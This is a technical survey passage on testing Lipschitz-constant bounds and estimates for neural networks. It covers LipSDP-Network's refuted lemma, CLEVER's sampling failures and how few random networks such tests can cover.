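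Jordan and Dimakis found the same tendency. They trained networks of different widths, each with two inputs and two hidden layers, on one data set. The exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the absolute error of the fast methods kept growing, so the relative error must have grown too. When they varied the depth, the estimates rose so fast that the plot needed a logarithmic scale. The absolute errors also increased as they trained a network with layers of 20, 40 and 20 units. The exact constant rose during training too, so the larger errors may partly reflect the larger constant.

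The result of Dirksen and colleagues helps explain this for the product of norms. In their setting, each square hidden layer has a Euclidean norm of about 2.8, a standard result for random matrices, so each additional layer multiplies the product by about 2.8. The true constant grows only with √ln(eL), which rises from 1 for one hidden layer to 1.8 for ten. The product also grows with the square root of the width, while the true constant does not depend on width once the layers are wide enough. For random networks of this kind, the relative error of the product therefore grows without bound as depth or width increases, and we can infer very little about the error at 1,000 units per layer from the error at 16. Trained networks may behave differently, but there is no reason to expect their errors to stay constant.

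Exact values are stronger evidence when the claim is about the small networks themselves. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to compare several ways of training the same small network. A penalty on the squared weights, which people often use to keep a network smooth, gave a higher Lipschitz constant than no penalty. Training on adversarial examples gave the lowest. A method with an error of several hundred percent could easily have got this order wrong. The experiment used one architecture and one data set, so the order may not hold for other networks.

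It is also easier to draw a general conclusion from a false bound than from a loose one. If a method is supposed to give an upper bound for every ReLU network, one small network whose exact Lipschitz constant exceeds the method's bound refutes that claim.

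## A published Lipschitz bound refuted by a small counterexample

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presented three variants of LipSDP, with a proof meant to cover them all. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) used a network with two hidden neurons to show that the most accurate variant can return an estimate far below the true Lipschitz constant. The mistake in the proof is small enough to follow by hand.

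### How LipSDP turns slopes into a bound

ReLU and tanh never decrease, and they never rise faster than their input. So if a neuron's input changes by d and its output changes by s, then s lies between 0 and d, which means that

s(d − s) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues allow any activation function whose slope stays between two limits α and β, and the inequality then becomes (s − αd)(βd − s) ≥ 0. The limits don't have to be tight. For the sigmoid, the paper uses 0 and 1, although the slope never exceeds 1/4. In a network with one hidden layer, this makes the bound four times as large as necessary, but still valid.

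Take a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and let its input change by Δx. The inputs of the hidden neurons change by d = W₁Δx, and the output of the network changes by W₂s, where s lists the changes in the neurons' outputs. The biases cancel, because they are the same before and after the change. To prove that √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, LipSDP looks for weights λᵢ ≥ 0, one per neuron, such that

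ρ|Δx|² − |W₂s|² − Σ 2λᵢsᵢ(dᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0

for every Δx and every s, including combinations that no activation function produces. In an actual network the sum is never negative. The inequality therefore implies that |W₂s|² is at most ρ|Δx|², which is the Lipschitz bound.

The left side is quadratic, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ for which suitable weights exist is therefore a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find its global minimum. For slope limits 0 and 1, Fazlyab and colleagues write the sum as 2sᵀT(d − s), where the matrix T, called the multiplier, has the weights λᵢ on its diagonal.

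For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose true constant is 1, we can solve the program by hand. Both neurons receive the same change d, and the output changes by s₁ − s₂. With ρ = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the expression simplifies to a square:

d² − (s₁ − s₂)² − 2s₁(d − s₁) − 2s₂(d − s₂) = (d − s₁ − s₂)².

A square is never negative, so LipSDP proves a bound of 1, which is exact. The product of the layers' norms gave 2.

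### Three variants and their tests

For a deeper network, LipSDP uses a single matrix T with a row and a column for each neuron across all layers. The variants differ in how many weights determine T. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons, which makes 5,050 weights for 100 neurons. Extra weights give the program more ways to prove a bound, so the smallest provable bound is lower or unchanged, but the computation takes longer. For very deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of layers, bound each block separately and multiply the results.

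On networks with five hidden layers, trained to classify MNIST digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than greedy SeqLip and than CPLip, whose running time grows exponentially with depth. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, while LipSDP-Layer took 3 and 473 seconds. LipSDP-Neuron bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes when the network was split into five-layer blocks.

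The paper also reports smaller bounds for networks trained to resist adversarial examples than for networks trained normally. A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller Lipschitz constant, but Jordan and Dimakis found the same ordering when they computed exact constants on one small network.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP-Network on a random network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and normally distributed weights. They added weights for more and more randomly chosen pairs of neurons and recorded the bound and the running time, which grew quadratically. They concluded that this variant was the most accurate but too slow for even modestly large networks. They also report that, in their experiments, the bounds from the full set of pairs almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which would make the variant nearly exact.

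### Two ReLUs that break the lemma

The weights for pairs are based on the fact that the slope limits also hold between two neurons at a single network input, because all neurons apply the same activation function φ. If the two neurons receive u₁ and u₂, then φ(u₁) − φ(u₂) lies between 0 and u₁ − u₂. But a Lipschitz bound compares two network inputs, so it needs an inequality about how the neurons' values change between them, which Lemma 1 of the paper is meant to provide.

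For neurons 1 and 2, the lemma allows T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). With this T, the term 2sᵀT(d − s) becomes

2(s₁ − s₂)[(d₁ − d₂) − (s₁ − s₂)],

and according to the lemma it is never negative.

Let the inputs of two ReLUs move from (0, −1) to (1, 0). Both inputs rise by 1, so d₁ − d₂ = 0. The outputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so s₁ − s₂ = 1. The expression equals 2 · 1 · (0 − 1) = −2, so the lemma is false.

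The left side of the matrix inequality printed in the paper is also −2. For slope limits 0 and 1, it is 2dᵀTs − 2sᵀTs, where T has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so Td = 0 and sᵀTs = 1. Pauli and colleagues use the inputs (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0) and report −2. The correct value is −3, but any negative value refutes the lemma.

With a diagonal T, each term involves the change in only one neuron. In the example, s₁(d₁ − s₁) = 1 · 0 and s₂(d₂ − s₂) = 0 · 1, so both terms are zero. In general, each neuron's slope limits make its term nonnegative, so adding the terms with nonnegative weights can't give a negative number.

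The proof of Lemma 1 goes wrong when it shifts each neuron's starting point to zero. It replaces φ with the change in output as a function of δ, φ(z + δ) − φ(z). It then applies a second lemma that requires every neuron to have the same activation function, but the shifted function depends on z and so can differ between neurons. In the example, the first ReLU starts at 0 and the second at −1, so their shifted functions are ReLU(δ) and ReLU(δ − 1). At δ = 1, these equal 1 and 0.

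The second lemma is correct, so the inequality for pairs holds when all neurons start from the same value. This happens in a network without biases when the starting input is zero. Testing only changes from the zero input in such networks would not have revealed the error.

### A bound of almost zero for a cosine

A theorem can be true even if its proof relies on a false lemma, so Pauli and colleagues also give a network for which the bound itself fails. It has one input and two tanh neurons, and its formula simplifies to

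g(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, g stays within 0.0843 of the cosine, whose steepest slope is 1. The steepest slope of g is about 0.93.

LipSDP-Network accepts every positive ρ for this network, however small. As in f, both neurons receive the same change d, and the output changes by s₁ − s₂. Because d₁ − d₂ = 0, the term for the pair is −2(s₁ − s₂)². If the pair has weight 1 and the individual neurons have weight 0, the expression that has to stay nonnegative is

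ρd² − (s₁ − s₂)² + 2(s₁ − s₂)² = ρd² + (s₁ − s₂)².

It is nonnegative for any ρ > 0, so the program returns a claimed bound as close to zero as the solver's precision permits. Dividing a classifier's margin by this value would certify the classifier against perturbations of almost any size. This refutes Theorem 1 of the original paper, which covers networks with one hidden layer, and Theorem 2, which extends the claim to any number of layers.

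LipSDP-Network also returns almost zero for f, because f has the same weights as g and differs only in its biases and activation function. The ReLUs in f receive (0, −1) at x = 0 and (1, 0) at x = 1, the same two points that violate the lemma. With a diagonal T, the program returns 1 for both networks, which is exact for f and slightly loose for g.

The bound fails because the inequality for pairs assumes in effect that the two neurons start from the same value, which is true only when their biases are equal. The program does not include the biases, so it is the same for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) as for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is zero everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Any valid bound computed from the weights alone has to cover both networks, so it must be at least 1, the Lipschitz constant of the first.

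### Why earlier comparisons missed the error

Fazlyab and colleagues used a simple lower bound as a reference, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which is ‖W₂W₁‖ for one hidden layer. This is the Lipschitz constant of the linear network obtained by deleting the activation functions. In that linear network s = d for every neuron, so 2sᵀT(d − s) is zero for every T, including the faulty ones. Every ρ that the program accepts must therefore be large enough for the linear network too, so LipSDP with slope limits 0 and 1 can never return less than ‖W₂W₁‖, however wrong T may be.

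So comparing the bound with the reference value ‖W₂W₁‖ could not have exposed the error. For f and g, the reference value is 0, and the false bound also approaches 0. When LipSDP-Network returns a value close to ‖W₂W₁‖, the bound may be accurate, or the false inequalities may have made it too low.

The reference isn't always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant either. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. In a ReLU network, the product is guaranteed to be an actual slope only if some input activates every ReLU. LipSDP-Neuron's results on the MNIST networks are valid upper bounds, but they aren't proven tight just because they are close to this reference.

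Jordan and Dimakis had a better reference, the exact constants from LipMIP. They compared these with LipSDP-Network, which still showed a positive average error in every experiment. A positive average does not rule out a violation on a single network. The average error on the synthetic data was +39% over 20 networks, which could come from nineteen errors of +42% and one of −25%. The paper lists standard deviations for the running times but not for the errors.

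Multiplying LipSDP's result by √n, to compare it with the ℓ∞ constant, may also have hidden errors. If the steepest gradient of an MNIST network were nonzero for only one pixel, the Euclidean and ℓ∞ constants would be equal, and a LipSDP result 28 times too small would still pass as an upper bound after the multiplication. Gradients of trained networks are less extreme, but most still leave some room for a false bound to pass. Comparing a global bound with local constants leaves more room.

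This explanation is an inference from the set-up, and the tables do not list the unconverted values needed to check it. LipSDP-Network may also have been right on all of those networks, since a bound derived from a false inequality can still be true. Splittgerber's exact constants were Euclidean and covered all inputs, so they needed no conversion and applied to the same region as the bound. This made the false bound on his 24-ReLU network obvious.

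### Bounds that replaced it

Pauli and colleagues repair the theorem by requiring T to be diagonal. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already used a diagonal T, so the MNIST comparison with SeqLip and CPLip and the running times for large networks still hold. The repair removes only the variant that was supposed to give nearly exact values.

They then trained networks with the repaired bound as a penalty. On MNIST, this reduced the bound from 96.6 to 8.74, while accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%. An ordinary penalty on squared weights reduced the bound to 9.49, but accuracy dropped to 90.58%. Training with the repaired bound took 2,566 seconds instead of less than a minute.

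A false bound would be especially harmful in this role, because training could reduce the penalty by moving towards networks for which the bound is false. Two neurons with equal input weights and opposite output weights, as in g, would add almost nothing to a penalty based on LipSDP-Network, no matter how steep the function they produce.

Later papers have kept the diagonal form. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, state in a footnote that Lemma 1 is incorrect and that T must be diagonal. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, also restrict T to diagonal matrices and cite the counterexample as the reason. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) also uses diagonal matrices in the inequality for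 activation functions that act on each coordinate separately.

Constraints that link neurons can still be valid if they follow from a property of how outputs change when inputs change. Pauli and colleagues (2024) derive such constraints for MaxMin, an activation function that sorts two numbers. Each output depends on both inputs, so the slope limits for single neurons do not apply. If MaxMin is rewritten with ReLUs, the diagonal version of LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant is 1.

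Sorting never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs, and it leaves the sum of the numbers unchanged. So if two numbers change by d₁ and d₂, and their sorted outputs change by s₁ and s₂, then s₁² + s₂² ≤ d₁² + d₂² and s₁ + s₂ = d₁ + d₂, whatever the starting values. The paper combines these two constraints into matrices with off-diagonal entries, and does the same for GroupSort, which sorts larger groups. It derives similar constraints for Householder activations, which reflect some inputs and leave others unchanged.

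For ReLUs, Ebihara and colleagues use another kind of multiplier, called copositive. A matrix M is copositive if xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries. This suits ReLUs because ReLU(t) and ReLU(t) − t are never negative, which the slope limits alone do not imply.

The faulty variant still appears in the literature. A table that Bhowmick and colleagues published in 2021, after the refutation, lists LipSDP as an upper bound without distinguishing its variants. In Splittgerber's 2026 comparison, LipSDP-Network returned 1.30 instead of 1.74. Certifying a classifier with the false value would give a radius 34% larger than the true constant justifies. Readers cannot tell from the name LipSDP alone whether a published bound is valid.

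## CLEVER and the limits of estimates from sampled gradients

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) only estimates the Lipschitz constant, so no single network can refute it the way one small network refuted LipSDP-Network's claimed upper bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a robustness score for image classifiers far too large for exact methods. It is unclear how far a good result on small networks generalizes to classifiers of that size.

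### From sampled gradients to a score

CLEVER starts from an image x₀, the class that the network predicts for it, and one other class. The margin g is the difference between the scores of these two classes. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, and keep the largest gradient norm in the batch.
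3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper endpoint a as the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Report g(x₀)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

The original experiments used these settings, with R = 5. The score for a change to any other label is the smallest score over all other classes. On one graphics card, a batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, so the full procedure takes over an hour for one image and one target class.

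The fit is there because the true maximum probably lies above every sampled value. A theorem from extreme value theory says that if the maximum of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution with some spread as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Gradient norms are bounded here, so Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper end. In it, the probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

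exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where b sets the scale and c the shape.

ReLU networks don't meet the theorem's condition. Their gradient norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for one hidden layer, and the largest value has a positive probability. As n grows, the sampled maximum becomes almost certain to equal that value, so its limiting distribution is a single point. With batches of 1,024 and a huge number of linear pieces, the maxima may still look smoothly distributed and the fit may still be a useful approximation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the fitted endpoint is the true maximum.

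### Fit tests and attacks

Weng and colleagues validated CLEVER on eleven networks in two ways. First, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 500 maxima for each image with the fitted curve. The fit passed at the 5% level for 93.3% to 100% of images, depending on the network, norm and target class.

These rates are suspiciously good, because a properly calibrated test rejects about 5% of fits even when the distribution is exactly right, and this one rejected at most 2% on ten of the eleven networks. The standard test was probably too lenient because the curve was fitted to the same 500 maxima used to test it. Even a stricter test would compare the curve only with gradients that the algorithm sampled, so it could not detect larger ones that the algorithm missed.

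The second check compared CLEVER's scores with attacks. If an attack changes the label, the largest safe radius can be no bigger than the attack's perturbation, so a larger score overestimates that radius. The strongest attack in Euclidean distance was Carlini and Wagner's, which uses optimization to search for a small perturbation. CLEVER's score exceeded the size of this attack's perturbation for at most 4% of images on two of the three large ImageNet classifiers, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues stress that the excess was fairly small in these cases.

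On some of the small networks, the average CLEVER score was larger than the average perturbation the attack needed. On a one-hidden-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the score against the runner-up class averaged 0.599, while the attack needed 0.262. On an MNIST network with capped ReLUs, the score against the least likely class averaged 3.312, while the attack needed 2.349.

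CLEVER scores below the size of the attack's perturbation are weak evidence that CLEVER works, because the attack might have missed an even smaller perturbation that changes the label. Weng and colleagues read a small gap between the score and the perturbation size as a sign that the attack is nearly optimal, and a large gap as a hint that a better attack exists, but both readings assume that the score is right.

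### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example takes a vulnerable classifier and adds a first layer that rounds each pixel to one of 255 steps. The image hardly changes, so the classifier is about as vulnerable as before. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. This is called gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

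A staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps raises the true constant and makes a sample less likely to land on one. Two ReLUs are enough to show the effect:

s(x) = 10⁷ · [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10⁻⁷)].

This function rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 10⁻⁷ and is flat everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is ten million. Suppose a classifier outputs "high" when s(x) > 1/2, and CLEVER scores the input x = 0.5 with R = 1.5. CLEVER then samples from the interval between −1 and 2, and there is about a 98% chance that all 512,000 samples miss the ramp. If they do, the 500 maxima are all zero and the score is 1.5, the highest possible, even though the label changes at a distance of 0.5.

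Gradients can also vanish through rounding. A sigmoid unit with a very large input is so flat that a computer may store its slope as exactly zero. Goodfellow objects that CLEVER then returns a high score without warning, and the user can't tell it from the score of a robust network.

### The reply and what it leaves standing

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they always compute gradients from the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities, so saturation in that conversion can't hide the gradient. They also sample many points throughout the ball, so some are likely to fall outside a small patch of masked gradients around the image.

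For layers such as rounding, Weng and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which applies the rounding in the forward calculation but treats it as the identity in the backward calculation, because the rounded image is close to the original. BPDA requires knowing what the network does to its input, but they intend CLEVER for designers who do know.

A test of BPDA on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, used 100 images. Reducing the colour depth from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average CLEVER scores by 22% to 28%, and JPEG compression lowered them by 19% to 22%. So with BPDA, neither transformation made the network look more robust. There were no exact values to compare the scores with, so there was no way to check whether any of them were right.

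The reply stops the staircase from fooling CLEVER if the user recognizes the rounding layer, but it doesn't restore the mathematical argument behind the score. With 3-bit colour, raising a pixel from 31 to 32 (out of 255) changes its rounded value from 0 to 32, so a tiny change of input can make the defended network's output jump. Dividing that network's margin by a constant estimated from the undefended network's gradients therefore doesn't give a proven safe radius. Using logits also doesn't solve the problem of saturated sigmoids in the hidden layers.

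The ramps are a harder case because backpropagation returns the correct slope at every sampled point, so the user has no sign that BPDA is needed. Wide sampling doesn't help either if the ramps are narrow everywhere in the ball. Goodfellow's general point also applies to networks that nobody designed this way, because a finite sample can't rule out a steep region between its points. *On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduces a second-order score, which uses the exact gradient at x₀ and a bound on how fast the gradient changes, but it estimates that bound by sampling too. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow and describes CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

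### Steep regions in two and ten dimensions

Goodfellow's ramps are extremely narrow, but with more inputs, sampling can miss even a fairly wide steep region. Suppose the input region is a cube, as it is when distance means the largest change in any coordinate, and the network is steep only inside a smaller cube with sides a fifth as long. With d inputs, the smaller cube fills 0.2^d of the input region's volume.

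| Inputs | Share of the region that is steep | Chance that 512,000 samples all miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | practically 0 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | practically 0 | about 9,400 |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 95% | 29 million |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ | practically 100% | about 3 × 10⁵⁴⁸ |

With two inputs, 74 samples are usually enough to hit the steep cube, but with ten inputs, CLEVER misses it 95% of the time even when it uses its full sample budget. The cube has the same width along every axis in both cases.

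A single ReLU can produce this kind of geometry. One example is 100 · ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 1)), with every input between 0 and 1. The ReLU is active only around the corner where all inputs equal 1, in a region that fills 1/d! of the cube. This region is half the square for two inputs but only one part in 3.6 million for ten, where 512,000 samples have an 87% chance of all missing it.

The Weibull fit can't make up for the missing samples. It can extrapolate when gradient norms rise gradually towards their maximum and the samples include part of that rise. In the ReLU example, every gradient outside the corner is zero, so samples that miss the corner give the fit no information about the steep part. Weng and colleagues suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing, and in most of their experiments it hardly changed between 50 and 500 batches. But the score can also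 stop changing because every batch misses the same region.

Another problem is that nearly all of a high-dimensional Euclidean ball's volume lies close to its surface. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if CLEVER draws points uniformly from a ball of radius 5, as the paper specifies, 99.8% of them lie more than 4.99 away from the image. The attack on the one-hidden-layer network needed an average perturbation of only 0.262, so CLEVER sampled practically no gradients between the image and the adversarial example. This may be why the average CLEVER score for that network was more than twice the size of the attack's perturbation.

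### What a match on a small network supports

CLEVER is usually accurate on networks with one input. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) compared its estimates with values from a validated method that also accounts for rounding error. On ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained to fit eleven data points, CLEVER's average error was about −1%. Its average errors were far larger on Jordan and Dimakis's networks, which had 10 to 784 inputs.

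Even with one input, CLEVER produced an outlier. At one point in the training of a network with 3,000 hidden neurons, it estimated the Lipschitz constant at about 127, when the true value was 2.45. Since sampled slopes are lower bounds, the error most likely came from the fitted endpoint. Without the validated value, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues could not have distinguished this error from a real jump in the constant during training.

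An average error of −1% is good evidence that the program computes gradients correctly and that its samples were dense enough on those networks. It is weak evidence about a network with 784 inputs, because the density of the samples changes with the number of inputs and no theorem extends the result to networks with more inputs.

The same match is stronger evidence for a proven upper bound. If the proof and the code are correct, the bound holds for networks of every size, however loose it gets, so the small test checks for mistakes in either. Each network tested without a violation makes a mistake somewhat less likely.

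### CLEVER in recent work

CLEVER is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) made it available in a software library, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as an estimation method. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it as a metric for four image classifiers, but with 100 sampled points per input instead of 512,000. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an average distance as the CLEVER score and takes a low value to mean that a class's samples cluster tightly, so its score seems to be a different quantity.

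Some papers also blur the distinction between estimates and bounds. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists CLEVER among methods for computing tighter upper bounds. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) needs a Lipschitz constant to keep a learning system within safe limits, and suggests estimating it with an older relative of CLEVER that fits the same distribution to slopes between pairs of data points. Weng and colleagues had already tested that approach on an MNIST network. It gave safe radii between 7.9 and 9.9 before capping, but the attack succeeded at distances of 1.5 to 2.4. The slope between two random points captures only the part of the gradient along the line between them, which is usually small when there are many inputs, so the approach may work better on systems with few variables.

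*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that unless every possible input has been sampled, the data can provide a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant but no upper bound. Computing an upper bound requires the network's weights, which *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses to compute certified local bounds for regions with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256.

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) presents Quad-CLEVER, an estimate that doesn't sample gradients. It takes the gradient and curvature of the margin at the image itself, along the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and solves a quadratic equation for the distance at which the margin reaches zero. Xu, Wang and Lu use this distance to predict how many steps an attack on a pedestrian detector will need, so that the attack can use more computation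 on harder images. They don't present it as a certified radius. In this use, a wrong estimate wastes some computing time or makes an attack fail.

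## What a sample of random networks can represent

The steepest gradient in a sample of inputs can show that a claimed upper bound is too low, though it can't certify a network. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, used this check to test several methods on ten random networks for each combination of size and sparsity. Many papers in this field test their tools on samples of about ten networks.

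### Ten networks per setting

Chen and colleagues bound the ℓ∞ constant, which is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries. They give each ReLU a variable u for its slope, and if z is the ReLU's input, they require

u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first condition makes u either 0 or 1, and the second makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Maximizing the slope under these conditions is exact but hard, so they relax the problem by replacing products of variables with new variables and keeping only some of the conditions that tie the products to the originals. Dropping conditions can only raise the maximum, so it is still an upper bound. The simplest version is Shor's relaxation. Their own versions, HR-1 and HR-2, keep more conditions, but only within small groups of variables. "HR" stands for "heuristic relaxation" because the conditions are chosen heuristically, though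 the bound is still guaranteed. The main competitor, LipOpt, uses linear programs and lets u take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of z. LipOpt-4 gives tighter bounds than LipOpt-3 but is much slower.

The networks with one hidden layer have 10, 20, 40 or 80 inputs and the same number of ReLUs. Those with two hidden layers range from [10, 10, 10] to [40, 40, 10], counting the inputs. A number s, which the paper calls the sparsity, sets how far from the diagonal of the weight matrix the nonzero weights may lie, so a larger s means fewer zeros. The global experiments cover 26 settings with one hidden layer and 29 with two, each with ten networks, and the plots show the median and quartiles for each setting. The lower bound is the steepest gradient found at 50,000 random points.

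For local constants, where each input can move by 0.1, HR-2 gave tighter bounds than Shor's relaxation on one-hidden-layer networks when s exceeded 40, but took about five times as long. On two-hidden-layer networks, HR-2 gave tighter bounds than HR-1 when s exceeded 40, but took about three times as long. LipOpt-3 did well only on sparse networks.

The paper also lists "global" bounds for one random network per setting. The HR column below shows HR-2 for the networks with one hidden layer and HR-1 for the networks with two.

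| Layer sizes | s | Steepest sample | HR | LipOpt-3 | LipOpt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| 80, 80 | 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 | 2.86 | out of memory |
| 80, 80 | 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 | 4.68 | out of memory |
| 40, 40, 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 40 | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 80 | 0.62 | 2.05 | 3.57 | out of memory |

### What a bracket can decide

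A single upper bound below the steepest sample would prove the method wrong. Every bound in the table passes this check, which Chen and colleagues call "a basic necessary condition of consistency".

The true constant lies between the steepest sample and the lowest valid upper bound, which also limits how loose a bound can be. On the densest network with one hidden layer, HR-2's 2.68 is at most 44% too high, because the true constant is at least 1.86. On the sparsest network with two hidden layers, a second upper bound, LipOpt-4, shows that the constant is at most 0.29, so HR-1's 0.50 is at least 72% too high. Most of the gap between 0.50 and the sampled 0.20 therefore comes from HR-1 rather than the sampling.

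On the densest network with two hidden layers, the bracket runs from 0.62 to 2.05, and the table doesn't show where in that range the constant lies. If it were 1.5, a faulty method that returned 1 would pass the check. Exact values could have been computed for the smallest networks in the study, since 10 ReLUs have at most 1,024 activation patterns.

Chen and colleagues also restricted each input to the range from −10 to 10 to avoid numerical trouble, so a "global" bound may fail outside that range.

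### How many networks are enough

Suppose a tool returns a false bound on a fraction p of the networks that some recipe generates. The chance that n independent networks from this recipe include no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean results:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Networks without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
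|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

A tool that shows no errors on ten random networks could still be wrong on a quarter of such networks. If it is wrong on 5% of them, a test on ten networks will miss the fault 60% of the time.

Pooling the results gives a tight limit only on the failure rate averaged over the settings. If all 550 networks behind the 55 settings had passed, that limit would be 0.54%, but the limit for any single setting would still be 25.9%. The single-setting limit matters for a bug that appears only in dense networks with two hidden layers, because such a bug would affect only a few settings. Testing several questions on one network doesn't increase the number of networks sampled either. Jordan and Dimakis used 20 boxes for each MNIST network, which tells us more about each network but leaves the number of networks at 20.

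The formula also holds only if the test detects every failure. When the reference is a sampled lower bound, some false bounds pass, so the limit must be divided by the fraction of false bounds that the test catches. If it catches half of them, ten clean results allow a failure rate of up to 52%. If it catches a tenth, ten clean results give no limit, and 5,000 give a limit of 0.6%.

Runs that don't finish also limit what a sample can represent. LipOpt-4 ran out of memory on most of the networks in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so even if its completed runs showed no errors, that result would cover only the networks it can handle, which tend to be sparse.

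Using the formula requires comparing the bound with the reference on each network separately and counting the failures. The positive average errors of LipSDP-Network did not show whether its bound was false on some network, and medians and quartiles can hide failures too. If a tool's bound is false on two networks out of ten, even the lower quartile of the ratio between bound and constant can be above 1. Chen and colleagues plot the median and quartiles of each method, which is a sensible way to compare tightness but doesn't show whether a bound failed on any one network.

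The smallest ratio of upper to lower bound would be more informative for this purpose than the median, because even one ratio below 1 means the tool is wrong.

### What the distribution leaves out

The limit on the failure rate applies only to networks generated by the same procedure as the sample, including its layer sizes, weight distribution, biases and pattern of zeros. A fault that depends on an unusual arrangement of weights may almost never appear on these networks but be common on others.

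A large random sample can miss an error like the one in LipSDP-Network. The network that refuted it has two neurons with the same input weights but different biases. Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed. With two inputs, the weight vectors of two neurons have a one in four chance of pointing within 45° of each other. With 80 inputs and 80 neurons, the chance that any of the 3,160 pairs is that close is less than one in a billion, so thousands of such networks would almost certainly contain nothing that resembles the counterexample. If all biases were set to zero, even two neurons with the same input weights would not reveal the error, because they would cancel exactly and the reported bound of almost zero would be correct.

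Neurons that are less alike may still cause smaller errors, so a random sample might have revealed a milder form of the fault. Training fits all neurons to the same data, so it may produce similar neurons much more often than random drawing does. Still, someone who understood the lemma would have found the error faster by building a network with two parallel neurons than by drawing networks at random.

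The same reasoning applies to samples of trained networks. Twenty networks that differ only in their random seed represent one architecture, one data set and one training script.

### Reference values from theory

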